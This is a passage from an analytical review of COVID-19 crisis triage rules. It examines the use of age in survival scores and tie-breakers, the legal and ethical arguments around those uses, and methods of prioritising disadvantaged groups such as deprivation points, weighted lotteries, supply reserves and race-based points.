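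Colorado's December 2020 rule used age as a predictor of survival. According to Herington and colleagues, it added 1 to 4 points for SOFA to points from an index of long-term illness that also counts age. Two patients with the same organ failure and diagnoses could therefore get different scores because one was older.

### Breaking ties by stage of life

The Massachusetts tie-breaker of 7 April sorted patients into five age bands and favoured the youngest. The published bands overlap, so a 65-year-old belongs to two of them. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health justified favouring younger patients as a way to give people an equal opportunity to pass through childhood, young adulthood, middle age and old age. It cited a federal influenza plan that put infants and children ahead of adults for vaccines, survey evidence that most people would favour younger patients in an absolute shortage,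 and a public consultation.

How much an age tie-breaker matters depends on how many patients share a priority group. In the Rochester records that Herington and colleagues used, 86 per cent of patients had a SOFA score of 7 or less, which put them in New York's top priority group. Two patients picked at random would be in the same New York group about three times in four (0.86² + 0.10² + 0.04² ≈ 0.75). New York would choose between them by lottery, but a state with equally wide groups and an age tie-breaker would in effect ration mostly by age.

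Idaho's rule had this structure. Its tie-breakers applied whenever a priority group contained more patients than there were ventilators. The state adopted the tie-breakers in January 2021 and activated its crisis standards that September. The table below compares Idaho's steps with those in the two Massachusetts versions.

| Step | Massachusetts, April 2020 | Idaho, January 2021 | Massachusetts, October 2020 |
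|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | younger age band: 0–17, 18–49, 50–65, 65–80, over 80 | children up to 17 | lower priority score |
| 2 | lottery | pregnancy of 28 weeks or more | substantially better chance of surviving the acute illness |
| 3 | | younger age band: 18–40, 41–60, 61–75, over 75 | patients under 18 |
| 4 | | people with tasks vital to the emergency response | lottery |
| 5 | | lottery | |

Idaho's age bands put a 60-year-old ahead of a 61-year-old but treat a 41-year-old and a 60-year-old as equals. The idea of life stages supports neither result, since nobody enters a new stage on their 61st birthday and 19 years is a large share of a life.

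The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's October revision still lets doctors consider age, along with frailty and severe illness, when they judge that patients with the same score have substantially different chances of surviving. At least two doctors must agree and document their reasons, and the oversight committee reviews such decisions for bias. Patients under 18 also keep their priority over adults with similar prospects. That priority would seldom matter during COVID-19, which affected adults more severely, and the state wanted large paediatric centres to treat children.

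Age can therefore affect the ranking of adults only when their priority scores are tied, so patient B still goes ahead of the younger patient A. The state also noted that COVID-19 patients usually arrive one after another, so hospitals seldom need to compare two at once. It therefore expected a large element of first-come, first-served allocation, and relied on regular reassessment to limit it.

### The case against using age

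Justice in Aging's *Age Discrimination in Idaho's Crisis Standards of Care* (2021), a complaint to OCR, objected that Idaho's tie-breaker could make age the only reason for refusing care to one of two clinically similar patients, such as a 60-year-old and a 61-year-old. It argued that the idea of life stages assumes an older person's preventable death is less tragic. More than 90 per cent of the state's COVID-19 deaths had been among people over 60, so the rule disadvantaged the people most in need of protection.

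AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, had raised similar concerns a year earlier. AARP Arizona's letter to the governor, *Arizona SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2020), asked the state to add age to its list of impermissible factors and to make saving lives the only criterion, without considering prognosis beyond immediate survival. These two requests conflict if age helps to predict who will survive. In a later joint letter, the Alliance for Aging Research (2023) made the narrower demand that age not be the sole determinant of access to a ventilator and that decisions rest on individual medical factors.

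The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids programmes that receive federal money to exclude people because of age, and the Affordable Care Act extends this protection in health care. Unlike the laws on race, however, the age law has a broad exception. HHS's *Age Discrimination Act Requirements* let a programme take age into account where this is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective set by statute. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

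- age stands in for some other characteristic;
- the programme has to measure or approximate that characteristic;
- age is a reasonable way to do so;
- measuring the characteristic directly in each person is impractical.

A life-stage tie-breaker fits these conditions badly. Age measures how much of life someone has had, but a hospital can run a triage system without measuring that, as New York's lottery shows. Using age to predict survival fits better, because a hospital that wants to save the most lives must estimate survival, which nobody can measure in advance. Michael Hermsen and colleagues make this argument in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), and add that federal health officials have approved the use of age in allocating vaccines, antiviral drugs and donor organs. Their co-author Govind Persad, a legal scholar, also helped write the *New England Journal*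 recommendations of 2020.

Justice in Aging replies that the clinical assessment already reflects age's effects on a patient's body, so adding age counts those effects twice. The studies below test this empirical claim.

OCR took a position between the two. According to the Network for Public Health Law, its guidance allowed an individual assessment to include age "under limited circumstances", but barred plans from naming age as a reason for lower priority, even as one factor among many. Two doctors could consider age when judging one patient, as in Massachusetts, but a state could not publish a formula that included it. The permitted use is harder to check than a formula, because outsiders can't see how much weight a doctor gives to age. Hermsen and colleagues point out that no court has tested OCR's informal guidance.

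The regulations also presume that special benefits for children are lawful, which may explain why the priority for under-18s remained. Justice in Aging accepted such benefits but not withholding care from older people. The distinction is weak when the number of ventilators is fixed, because reserving one for a child withholds it from an adult.

### The defence of life stages

According to *Frailty Triage*, it is arguably right to choose a child or young adult over an older adult even when their prognoses are equal, because the younger person has had less time to live and fewer good experiences. This argument for the life-stage tie-breaker doesn't require claiming that a young person's life is worth more.

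*Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a British study in which members of the public deliberated on that question, describes four principles that bear on age. The "fair innings" principle favours younger people so that they too can reach the later stages of life. The "life projects" principle favours young to middle-aged adults so that everyone has a chance to raise children or build a career. The egalitarian principle gives everyone the same priority, and the fourth principle is to save the most life-years. A five-year-old comes before a 35-year-old under fair innings but could come after under life projects. Massachusetts used fair innings to break ties and life-years to set its points.

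*Systemising triage* takes its reply to the charge of discrimination from earlier work by Persad and colleagues, who point out that every old person was once young. Someone who loses priority at 75 would have had it at 25, whereas a rule that favours one race never favours another. This reply is strongest when the rule is permanent. But a 78-year-old in 2020 faced a rule written that spring for a new emergency, and had probably never benefited from such a rule when young.

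Countries disagreed about fair innings. The same paper reports that guidelines from Australia and New Zealand, Canada and Pakistan included some version of it. Belgium's advisory committee on bioethics rejected it, as did Spain's health ministry, which thought it violated equal human dignity. Members of the public have often been more supportive. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, the life-stage tie-breaker was among the most widely accepted, though some Ontario participants saw little difference between it and plain age. *Age in the Time of COVID-19* cites a Swedish study in which people would, on average, sacrifice thirty-five 70-year-olds to save one 30-year-old. Hardly any official rule goes that far. Popular support also cannot show that a preference is fair to the people it disfavours.

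Persad and the physician Steven Joffe added an argument from racial justice. They argued that injustice shortens lives, so the most disadvantaged people are less likely to reach old age, and noted that 78 per cent of the Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19 belonged to minorities. *Healthcare Priorities* gives this argument limited support. It distinguishes giving priority to the young from giving lower priority to the old, and finds the first easier to accept. The October rule in Massachusetts fits this distinction, because it favours minors but doesn't rank a 30-year-old above a 72-year-old for being younger.

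### What age adds to SOFA

Hermsen and colleagues tested whether age improves predictions of survival, using the records of 7,660 adults who had needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals. Life support meant a ventilator, drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, or oxygen therapy for badly failing lungs. To imitate a severe surge, they sampled the records so that 90 per cent of admissions had a positive COVID-19 test. They built a score to predict death in intensive care or transfer to a hospice, using data from 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, and checked it at ten in the St Louis area.

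The score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

The committee behind the Massachusetts rule chose its weights, but the age weight of 0.26 comes from patient outcomes. At a given SOFA score, each extra ten years of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.36. The weight is the effect of one year of age divided by the effect of one SOFA point, so ten years add as much risk as 2.6 points. Together, these figures imply that one SOFA point raised the odds of death by about 13 per cent.

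The formula reverses the order of the patients compared earlier.

| Patient | SOFA score | Points for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 30 | 11 | 0.26 × 12 = 3.1 | 14.1 |
| C, aged 60 | 5 | 0.26 × 42 = 10.9 | 15.9 |
| B, aged 72 | 5 | 0.26 × 54 = 14.0 | 19.0 |

SOFA alone puts patients B and C ahead of A. With age included, A has the lowest risk of death and B the highest. The 4.9-point gap between them means that B's odds of death are about 1.8 times A's. C ranks ahead of B, even though C has an illness likely to be fatal within a year, because the score estimates only survival of the present episode.

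The formula depends on little evidence at the extremes. An 80-year-old with no organ failure gets 16.1 points, about the same as an 18-year-old with a SOFA score of 16. Only about 5 per cent of the life-support episodes behind the formula began with a SOFA score above 11.

Adding age improved the ranking in both sets of hospitals, as these AUCs show.

| Score | Chicago area, where the team built the formula | St Louis area, where it tested the formula |
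|---|---|---|
| SOFA in New York's three bands | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Full SOFA score | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| SOFA plus age | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In St Louis, New York's bands predicted deaths only slightly better than chance. Even with age added, the score would rank a patient who died as lower risk than a survivor in nearly four out of ten comparisons. The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for the St Louis hospitals, but the detailed results show this is the Chicago figure.

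In the St Louis hospitals, SOFA alone made large errors by age. It predicted that 13 per cent of patients under 40 would die, and 5 per cent did. Among those over 80 it predicted 14 per cent, and 31 per cent died. The double-counting objection does not hold here, because SOFA scores hardly reflected the effect of age. Patients over 80 had a lower average score than those under 40, 5.3 against 6.25, but died about six times as often.

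Some of that difference may reflect treatment choices as well as the body's ability to recover. Older patients and their families may decide sooner to stop life support, and the study counted a move to a hospice as a death. Doctors' decisions can also depend on age. In *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (2025), age in years was the only factor significantly linked to a refusal of intensive care. If doctors also end treatment earlier in older patients because they expect them to die, a formula built on the results will confirm that expectation. The size of this effect in the Midwestern data is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

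Adding age did less to reduce the racial errors in SOFA's predictions. In the Chicago area, SOFA predicted death in 23.6 per cent of Black patients' life-support episodes, and SOFA plus age predicted it in 22.7 per cent. The actual rate was 20.5 per cent. In St Louis, the predictions were 13.6 per cent without age and 13.4 per cent with it, and the actual rate was 12.0 per cent. Adding age removed less than a third of the error in Chicago and about an eighth in St Louis.

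### Whether the result holds beyond COVID-19

COVID-19 was unusually dangerous for older people, so age may predict survival less well in another emergency. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two predictors in 2,648 patients admitted with COVID-19 to the Yale New Haven hospitals and in 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic.

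| Patients | AUC of age alone | AUC of SOFA alone |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, all admissions | 0.795 | 0.679 |
| COVID-19, intensive care only | 0.698 | 0.562 |
| General intensive care, 2014–2015 | 0.628 | 0.735 |

Age predicted death better than SOFA among COVID-19 patients, but the reverse was true in general intensive care. Only a third of the COVID-19 patients who scored at or above the common SOFA cut-off of 6 died. Age predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients, both in COVID-19 and in general intensive care.

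These results don't show that a general triage rule should ignore age, because a weaker predictor can still add information to a stronger one, as age seems to do in the Rochester data. Two thirds of those patients did not have COVID-19, and Herington and colleagues estimated the effects of age and SOFA on survival together. By the same calculation as in the Midwestern study, ten years of age was equivalent to about 3.3 SOFA points, slightly more than Hermsen and colleagues found. However, all the Rochester patients had been on ventilators, and a pandemic that mainly killed young adults would need different weights.

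Other measures might replace age as a predictor of survival. *Geriatrics-focused indicators predict mortality more than age in older adults* reports that, among older people in hospital with COVID-19, measures specific to geriatric care predicted death better than age did. The review *Admission to intensive care* (2026) recommends judging benefit by frailty, long-term illness, organ function and how well patients managed before admission, and allows age to count only through its link with prognosis. This would help a healthy 80-year-old. But scoring how well people manage everyday tasks would revive the objections that disabled people made to Alabama's and Utah's rules, and a triage officer with 90 minutes may not have the information, whereas age is already in every patient's record.

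### Lives, life-years and race in Rochester

Herington and colleagues simulated a rule that ranked patients only by ten-year age bands and broke ties by lottery. They compared it with Colorado's rule and three others, again with one ventilator for every two patients. They did not test the formula that combines SOFA with age. The table shows how many more lives and life-years each rule saved per thousand patients than a lottery did.

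| Rule | Lives, all patients | Lives, Black patients | Lives, Hispanic patients | Lives, White patients | Life-years, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 3,419 |
| Colorado, 2020 | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 2,681 |
| Full SOFA score | 16.7 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 842 |
| New York, 2015 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | about 410 |
| Maryland, 2021 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | about 420 |

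The two rules that counted age saved the most lives and the most life-years, because younger patients were more likely to survive and had more years ahead of them. Survival to discharge fell from 93 per cent among patients under 25 to 50 per cent among those over 85. A planner who cares about lives, one who cares about life-years and one who believes in fair innings could all have chosen the age bands.

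The aims can still conflict when a younger patient is much sicker than an older one, and they could conflict overall in a disease that was deadlier for the young. But the Rochester result weakens the argument that triage rules should drop age because it serves only the aim of saving life-years.

Black and Hispanic patients gained most from the age bands because they were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for White patients. They made up a fifth of the admissions and about three quarters of the additional survivors. White patients received fewer ventilators under the age bands than under a lottery, but slightly more of them survived, presumably because the ventilators went to younger White patients with better chances of survival.

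The paper's abstract reports no significant racial disparities for Maryland or New York. But in the detailed simulation results, Maryland's rule saved 13.6 lives per thousand Black patients and 8.1 per thousand White patients, and the margins of error do not overlap. This difference is far smaller than the one under the age bands.

New York's rule produced the most equal gains. Herington and colleagues call this "levelling down" because it achieves equality by giving up large benefits to some groups for little benefit to others. Applied to the study's 3,707 admissions, the rates in the table imply that switching from New York's rule to the age bands would still result in about 25 fewer White survivors, along with about 70 more Black and Hispanic survivors.

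These numbers depend on several assumptions. The simulation counted patients as dead for lack of a ventilator when some might have survived on oxygen alone. If younger patients would have done so more often than older ones, the age bands gained less than the table suggests. Nobody in the simulation lost a ventilator at reassessment, though the real rules allowed it. The data did not include do-not-resuscitate orders or decisions to withdraw treatment. The simulation estimated patients' remaining years from national tables by age, sex and race, which give Black patients fewer years. The patients also came from one of two large hospital systems in the area, and poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the other.

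The benefit of using age bands also depends on how severe the shortage is. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age bands saved about five more lives per thousand than a lottery, and only 2.9 more than New York's rule. The researchers suggest that at this level of shortage, a simple, transparent rule that the public accepts may be worth more than the extra lives.

### Who pays for leaving age out

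Older people's advocates were right that Idaho's tie-breaker could refuse care to someone for being a year older, and that such a rule has nothing to do with medical need. A state that removed age altogether answered that complaint but lost information that helps predict survival. That moved it away from the aim of saving the most lives, which the advocates supported. These losses are estimates of what would have happened in a deeper shortage.

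Justice in Aging warned that age criteria and SOFA's errors would together harm older Black patients, and an age-based rule would refuse many of them. In Rochester, however, an age-based rule saved more Black patients in total because it favoured younger ones. If the Rochester figures hold elsewhere, removing age would save some older Black patients but lead to the deaths of a larger number of younger ones.

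A state could keep age in the survival estimate and leave it out of the tie-breaker. Patients would then lose priority for a higher risk of death, but not for having lived a long life. Massachusetts allows its doctors to do roughly this, but only among patients with equal scores. An 80-year-old refused a ventilator would notice little difference between the two reasons, but the difference would matter to an unusually healthy 80-year-old. That patient could move up if the estimate also included evidence of good health, but would always lose to a younger patient in a tie decided by years lived.

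## Giving extra priority to disadvantaged groups

Most revisions to triage rules in 2020 removed a factor, such as long-term life expectancy, or repaired a measurement, such as the kidney points. Neither change helps patients whose scores are accurate but who arrive sicker because of poverty or poor medical care. Riviello and colleagues explained the lower priority of Black patients in Boston this way. To help such patients, some planners gave disadvantaged people extra priority as a separate part of the rule, using points, weighted lotteries or a reserved share of the supply, and a few states counted race itself.

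### A point for living in a deprived area

In April 2021 White rewrote the Pittsburgh model policy so that a patient's address could change the priority score, with lower scores getting higher priority. The score starts with a forecast of survival to hospital discharge, preferably from LAPS2 because of SOFA's errors for Black patients. A risk of death below 25 per cent gets 1 point, and each further 25 percentage points of risk adds 1 point, up to 4. Patients whom doctors expect to die within a year get 4 more. The triage team then subtracts 1 point for living in a highly deprived area and 1 point for being a front-line essential worker.

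White measured deprivation with the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which ranks neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people on 17 measures of poverty, education, employment and physical surroundings. The policy uses a scale of 1 to 10, and patients whose neighbourhoods score 8 or more earn the point. A triage team can't investigate each patient's circumstances, but it can enter an address into an online calculator in under a minute.

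White justified the correction by arguing that disadvantaged patients tend to arrive sicker and that existing scores contain errors. The second reason matters less once a hospital has switched to a better-calibrated score, so the correction then mainly compensates patients for arriving sicker. Because of "major legal and political barriers", White did not use race.

The point for essential workers now rewards the risk they took, whether or not they will recover in time to return to work. The category includes bus drivers, grocery clerks, cleaners and farm workers. White expected this to narrow racial gaps too, because the essential workers who caught COVID-19 were disproportionately from minority groups.

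One point equals a quarter of the risk scale. Suppose a patient from a deprived area has a 60 per cent risk of death, and a patient from elsewhere has a 30 per cent risk. The first gets 3 points minus 1 for deprivation, and the second gets 2, so they tie, and the younger goes first if their ages differ significantly. If the ventilator goes to the patient from the deprived area, the chance of saving a life is 40 per cent instead of 70.

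The correction works differently in hospitals that use White's colour groups, because patients with up to 3 points are already in the red group. Among patients expected to live more than a year, it moves up only those with 4 points, whose risk of death is above 75 per cent. In a severe shortage, it would give intensive care to the disadvantaged patients least likely to survive and do nothing for those at moderate risk. White also left the published scale at 1 to 8, although a low-risk essential worker from a deprived area would score −1.

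Ross-Driscoll, Esper and colleagues tested the correction on 3,246 Black and White intensive care patients at four Atlanta hospitals (*Evaluating Approaches to Improve Equity in Critical Care Resource Allocation*, 2021). They started with a rule that gave points for SOFA score and for likely death within one or five years, then counted how many patients each change to the rule would move into the higher priority group at a cut-off of 3.

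| Change to the rule | White patients moved up | Black patients moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point off for living in a deprived area | 16 (about 1%) | 49 (about 3%) |
| No points for likely death within five years but not within one | 197 (about 13%) | 236 (about 14%) |

The deprivation point was better targeted than dropping the five-year forecast, since three quarters of the people it helped were Black. But it moved only 2 per cent of all patients, because it changes the outcome only for someone who lives in a deprived area and is just past the cut-off. Dropping the forecast helped far more people, in almost equal proportions by race.

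Neither change made a statistically significant difference to the racial distribution of scores. But Black and White patients' scores in Atlanta were already similar, differing by at most 2.2 percentage points at any cut-off, so the result could be different in a city with a wider gap. More than a third of the patients also lacked a doctor's forecast of longer-term survival.

### Choosing a person by address

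In *Social Factors and Critical Care Triage*, Hick and Hanfling (2021) objected to using the index to choose between patients. They supported sending tests, vaccines and early treatment to deprived areas, because a whole community gains when its residents are protected. But a ventilator helps one person, and a well-off resident of a deprived area could get it ahead of someone a few blocks away who was poorer and in worse health. They also doubted that social factors belong in bedside decisions, because weighing them is not a medical judgement.

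White and Lo replied that triage already accepts errors of this kind. If a perfectly calibrated score gives 100 patients a 75 per cent risk of death and a hospital refuses them all, 25 people who would have lived will die. They saw no reason to accept imperfect predictions of survival but reject imperfect predictions of disadvantage. They added that they wanted to reduce the effect of present-day inequality on COVID-19 deaths, not to compensate for historical injustice.

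This answers the complaint that the index is imprecise, but the index is harder to check than a survival score. A survival score uses the patient's own test results, and researchers can compare it with actual deaths. The index describes the patient's neighbourhood, and no agreed outcome would show whether a particular patient was disadvantaged. A hospital could still check whether residents of high-scoring areas arrive sicker, which is the harm the correction is meant to offset.

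The index itself has weaknesses. According to *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Singh built it in 2003 from 1990 census data, and most of its recent users rely on a later version, the Neighborhood Atlas. *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index* cites a study that found only a very weak relationship between Atlas scores and life expectancy in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Atlas doesn't put its 17 measures on a common scale before combining them, so measures in dollars, such as home values, count for much more than percentages. A poor tenant in an expensive city can therefore live in an area that the index doesn't rate as deprived.

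### Lotteries, plain and weighted

A lottery avoids these comparisons, but using one for ventilators leads to more deaths, as the simulations in Boston and Rochester showed. The loss of life is smaller for a scarce drug if planners first limit the draw to people with a similar need.

The usual alternatives for allocating drugs were less careful. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* covers 33 states that published their methods for allocating remdesivir, an early antiviral drug. Some sent it to hospitals on request or in order of arrival, while others used formulas based on patient numbers.

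UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's health system, used a weighted lottery to allocate remdesivir in May 2020. A patient's chance depended on whether they lived in a hard-hit area, were an essential worker or were likely to die within a year. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) reports that the lottery included more than 300 patients. Pennsylvania later recommended the method statewide.

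UPMC ran a simpler version in the winter of 2021–22, which McCreary, Essien and colleagues studied in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (2023). The drug was an antibody combination that protected people with weakened immune systems. UPMC had 450 doses for more than 200,000 potentially eligible patients, so its advisers limited the first draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immunity. Pennsylvania's guidelines did not allow direct use of race.

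People in areas with an Area Deprivation Index (ADI) score of at least 80, on a scale of 1 to 100, got two entries, and everyone else got one. Staff gave homeless people the maximum score. The hospitals searched their records for eligible patients instead of waiting for referrals, and allowed no exceptions for lower-risk patients.

Giving 1,800 people a second entry brought the total to 12,634 entries. Someone with one entry had about a 3.6 per cent chance of a dose and someone with two had about 7.1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for everyone in an unweighted draw. People from deprived areas won 131 of the 450 doses (29.1 per cent), compared with the 16.6 per cent expected without weighting.

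The effect by race was much smaller. Black patients won 41 doses, against an expected 32 in an unweighted draw. Only 45 per cent of the Black patients lived in deprived areas, and there were so many more White patients that they received 1,421 of the 1,800 extra entries. This is the intended result if the aim is to help people in poor areas, but it is a poorly targeted way to narrow the racial gap.

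Only 125 of the 450 lottery winners received the drug, including 118 of the 402 White winners (29.4 per cent) but just 3 of the 41 Black winners (7.3 per cent). Staff reached a smaller share of Black winners by telephone, a larger share turned out to be ineligible, for example because they had COVID-19, and a slightly larger share declined. The numbers are small, but this difference reversed the gain from weighting. UPMC repeated the draw as more doses arrived and eventually offered the drug to everyone in the group, so the lottery determined only the order in which patients were offered it.

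### Reserving part of the supply

A points rule uses the same ranking for every ventilator or dose, so any preference applies to the whole supply. Pathak and colleagues traced many of the disputes over triage to this single ranking. Planners in New York and Minnesota considered giving priority to health workers, but feared that workers would take every ventilator in a bad shortage.

A reserve system instead divides the supply into categories. Planners choose the categories, the number of units in each and how to rank patients within each. They also need to decide which category to fill first, because a patient can qualify for more than one.

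Suppose a hospital has ten doses for 20 patients, ranked from 1 (greatest expected benefit) to 20. Patients 2, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17 and 20 live in deprived areas. The hospital reserves two doses for them and leaves eight open to everyone. It uses the same medical ranking to allocate both the reserved and the open doses.

| Which doses go first | Open doses go to | Reserved doses go to | Patients from deprived areas served |
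|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1–10 | none | 4 |
| Two reserved, filled first | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 5 | 4 |
| Two reserved, filled last | 1–8 | 10, 12 | 5 |

If the hospital fills the reserved doses first, patients 2 and 5 get them. Both would have qualified for an open dose anyway, so the final list is the same as with no reserve. If it fills the open doses first, patients 2, 5 and 7 get those, and the reserved doses go to two more people. Patient 12 then gets a dose instead of patient 9.

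Economists call a reserve a minimum guarantee when its units are filled first, because it helps a group only if its members would otherwise get fewer than the reserved number. A reserve filled last is called over-and-above, because the group gets those units in addition to what its members win in the open category. The order can matter as much as the percentage. If this hospital reserved five doses and filled them first, patients 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 would get them and patients 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 would get the rest. The same ten patients would get doses if the hospital reserved two and filled them last.

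Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022) gave a larger example in *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic*. A hospital has 100 intensive care beds for 80 essential workers and 120 other patients, and both groups have the same spread of medical scores. If 20 beds are reserved for the workers, they get 40 beds in total when the hospital fills the reserve first and 52 when it fills it last. Absolute priority for workers would give them 80.

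The effect of filling a category later can be harder to predict when there are more categories. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues proved that it never reduces the number of the category's members served if there are at most five categories, each patient belongs to at most one preferred group, and all categories share a basic ranking. With six categories, they found a case where filling a category later left one of its members without a unit.

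Pathak and colleagues present the reserve system as a way to avoid using a single scale for values that have no common measure. But a planner who reserves two doses instead of three is still deciding how much medical benefit to give up for fairness. The advantage of a reserve is that its size limits this sacrifice, and people who disagree about the values can negotiate over that size. A reserve can also address the fear that a preferred group will take everything, which a points rule cannot.

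Reserves suit vaccines and drugs, which arrive in batches. Patients who need ventilators arrive one at a time, so to reserve ventilators a hospital would have to hold one open for someone who might not come, or keep a running count of who had received one. The pandemic reserve systems that Pathak and colleagues list all covered vaccines or drugs.

Massachusetts used a reserve system for antibody treatments. Hospitals first offered 80 per cent of the doses to all eligible patients, starting with those who were at least 65 or severely obese. They then offered the other 20 per cent to patients from socially vulnerable neighbourhoods or towns with high infection rates. Lotteries broke ties, and any unused reserved doses went to other eligible patients.

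### What vaccine reserves would do

In October 2020 a National Academies committee recommended reserving 10 per cent of COVID-19 vaccines for the most vulnerable quarter of areas in each state. Tennessee adopted a reserve that month, and more than a dozen states and other jurisdictions had followed by May 2021. Massachusetts set aside an extra 20 per cent for hard-hit communities. California reserved 40 per cent for the most disadvantaged quarter of communities and 20 per cent for each of the other three quarters. Connecticut first reserved 10 per cent for its target group on top of the group's share of the unreserved doses, then switched to guaranteeing the group at least 25 per cent of all doses, which could not help a group that was already getting that much.

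The committee measured vulnerability with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Social Vulnerability Index (SVI), which, unlike the ADI, includes race and ethnicity. In *What prioritizing worse-off minority groups for COVID-19 vaccines means quantitatively*, Schmidt, Ünver and colleagues (2020) used census and health survey data to model the committee's plan with each index. The table shows how many more doses minority groups (everyone except non-Hispanic White people) would be offered than under the same plan without a reserve. The figures are net of the doses that minority people in better-off areas would lose as those in the worst-off quarter of areas gain.

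| Doses offered nationally | Size of reserve | Net gain with SVI | Net gain with ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 million | 10% | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| First 48 million | 20% | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |
| First 161 million | 10% | 5.8 million | 3.5 million |
| First 161 million | 20% | 11.8 million | 7.2 million |

Using the index that excludes race reduces minority groups' gain by about two fifths. Both indices also move doses within racial groups. With a 10 per cent SVI reserve and 48 million doses, White people in the worst-off quarter gain 1.3 million offers, while minority people outside that quarter lose 0.8 million.

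Schmidt and colleagues noted that the SVI does more for minority groups but is easier to challenge in court, and that even an unsuccessful lawsuit could cause harmful delays. They suggested that removing race from the SVI might keep much of its advantage, but they had not finished testing this. The model counts offers of vaccine rather than vaccinations, and the UPMC lottery shows that offers can differ greatly from the treatment people receive.

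### Counting race directly

Some planners used race or ethnicity openly. Pathak and colleagues describe an uproar in April 2021 over Vermont's decision to give vaccine priority to Black adults and people from other minority communities, and mention similar schemes in Montana and Utah. Health officials in Richmond, Virginia, reserved shares of vaccine for older people, essential workers and people with illnesses. Race and ethnicity counted towards a person's priority within each share, but the published plan only partly specified how to combine them with other factors such as age.

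The dispute over drugs became most intense in the winter of 2021–22, when the omicron variant was spreading and states had too few antibody treatments and antiviral pills. Three states counted race in different ways.

| State | Credit for being non-White or Hispanic | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2 points in a risk score | The state removed the points in January 2022 |
| Minnesota | 2 points, the same as for diabetes or being 65 or older | The state removed the points in January 2022 |
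| New York | one risk factor, alongside medical conditions | Opponents sued, and the courts dismissed the case without ruling on the policy |

Officials justified the credit as a prediction of risk. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous Americans were more likely to be hospitalised with COVID-19 and to die of it. The Food and Drug Administration had also told doctors in its instructions for the antibody drugs that race or ethnicity might place a patient at high risk. New York's health department attributed the extra risk to longstanding health and social inequities.

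But a group's higher average risk doesn't show that every member should get the same number of points. Under Minnesota's rule, a healthy 40-year-old Black patient got 2 points and a healthy 64-year-old White patient got none, although the risk of dying of COVID-19 rises steeply with age. The rule also put everyone who was not White in a single category, although death rates differed among the groups in it.

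America First Legal, a conservative legal group, called the rules illegal discrimination and threatened to sue. Minnesota and Utah then dropped race from their scores. Utah's health department said it would instead place the drugs where communities of colour could easily get them.

New York kept its guidance, and two residents challenged it in federal court in *Roberts v. Bassett*. In March 2022 the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning they had not shown that the policy had harmed them or was about to. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023, when the shortage was over. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that any future rationing of treatment by race would deserve the Court's prompt review.

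No court therefore decided whether New York's rule was lawful. US courts generally allow a government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and only if the method is narrowly tailored to it. A state would have to explain why it could not use medical risk or neighbourhood instead, which would be hard when other states were using them. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, which makes a new racial points rule even harder to defend.

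### Unequal treatment or unequal results

Defenders of race-conscious priority argue that a rule can ignore race and still reproduce inequality. Osama, Razai and Majeed (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, made this argument about Britain, where the vaccine committee left ethnic minorities out of its top priority groups despite their higher rates of infection, hospitalisation and death. Opponents object that two patients with the same medical need should not be treated differently because of their race. A poor White patient with several risks could lose a dose to a healthier and wealthier patient from a minority group.

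The case for extra priority depends partly on the treatment. Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) note in *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation* that the ethical considerations may differ for vaccines and ventilators. One reason is that a vaccine prevents illness, so a group's higher risk of infection and death is a reason to vaccinate it early even if the only aim is to save lives. Someone who needs a ventilator is already critically ill, and their group's higher risk of infection does not make the ventilator more likely to work. Extra priority for ventilators must therefore be justified by fairness or by evidence that the survival score is wrong for that group.

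Each design answers some objections and leaves others.

| Design | Objection that it answers | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point off for a deprived area | An accurate survival score still penalises people for having had worse care | Can favour a patient with a much lower chance of survival; misses poor people in other areas |
| Plain lottery | No group should lose out because of a score | More deaths when doctors can predict survival; does nothing about unequal need |
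| Weighted lottery | Disadvantaged people should get more help, but nobody should lose all chance | Lower chances for everyone else; depends on the same index |
| Reserve filled last | A preferred group could otherwise take the whole supply | Some people with greater expected benefit miss out |
| Reserve filled first | No group should fall below a set share | May change nothing |
| Points for race | Neighbourhood measures miss many minority patients | Treats people differently by race; very likely to face a legal challenge |

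A neighbourhood index doesn't classify individuals by race, so it avoids most of the objection about unequal treatment, but minority groups lose much of the benefit. They lose about two fifths of it in the vaccine model, and at UPMC White patients received four in five of the extra lottery entries. Planners who chose an index for legal safety accepted that loss, while planners who wanted to reduce the effects of poverty had no reason to consider it a loss.

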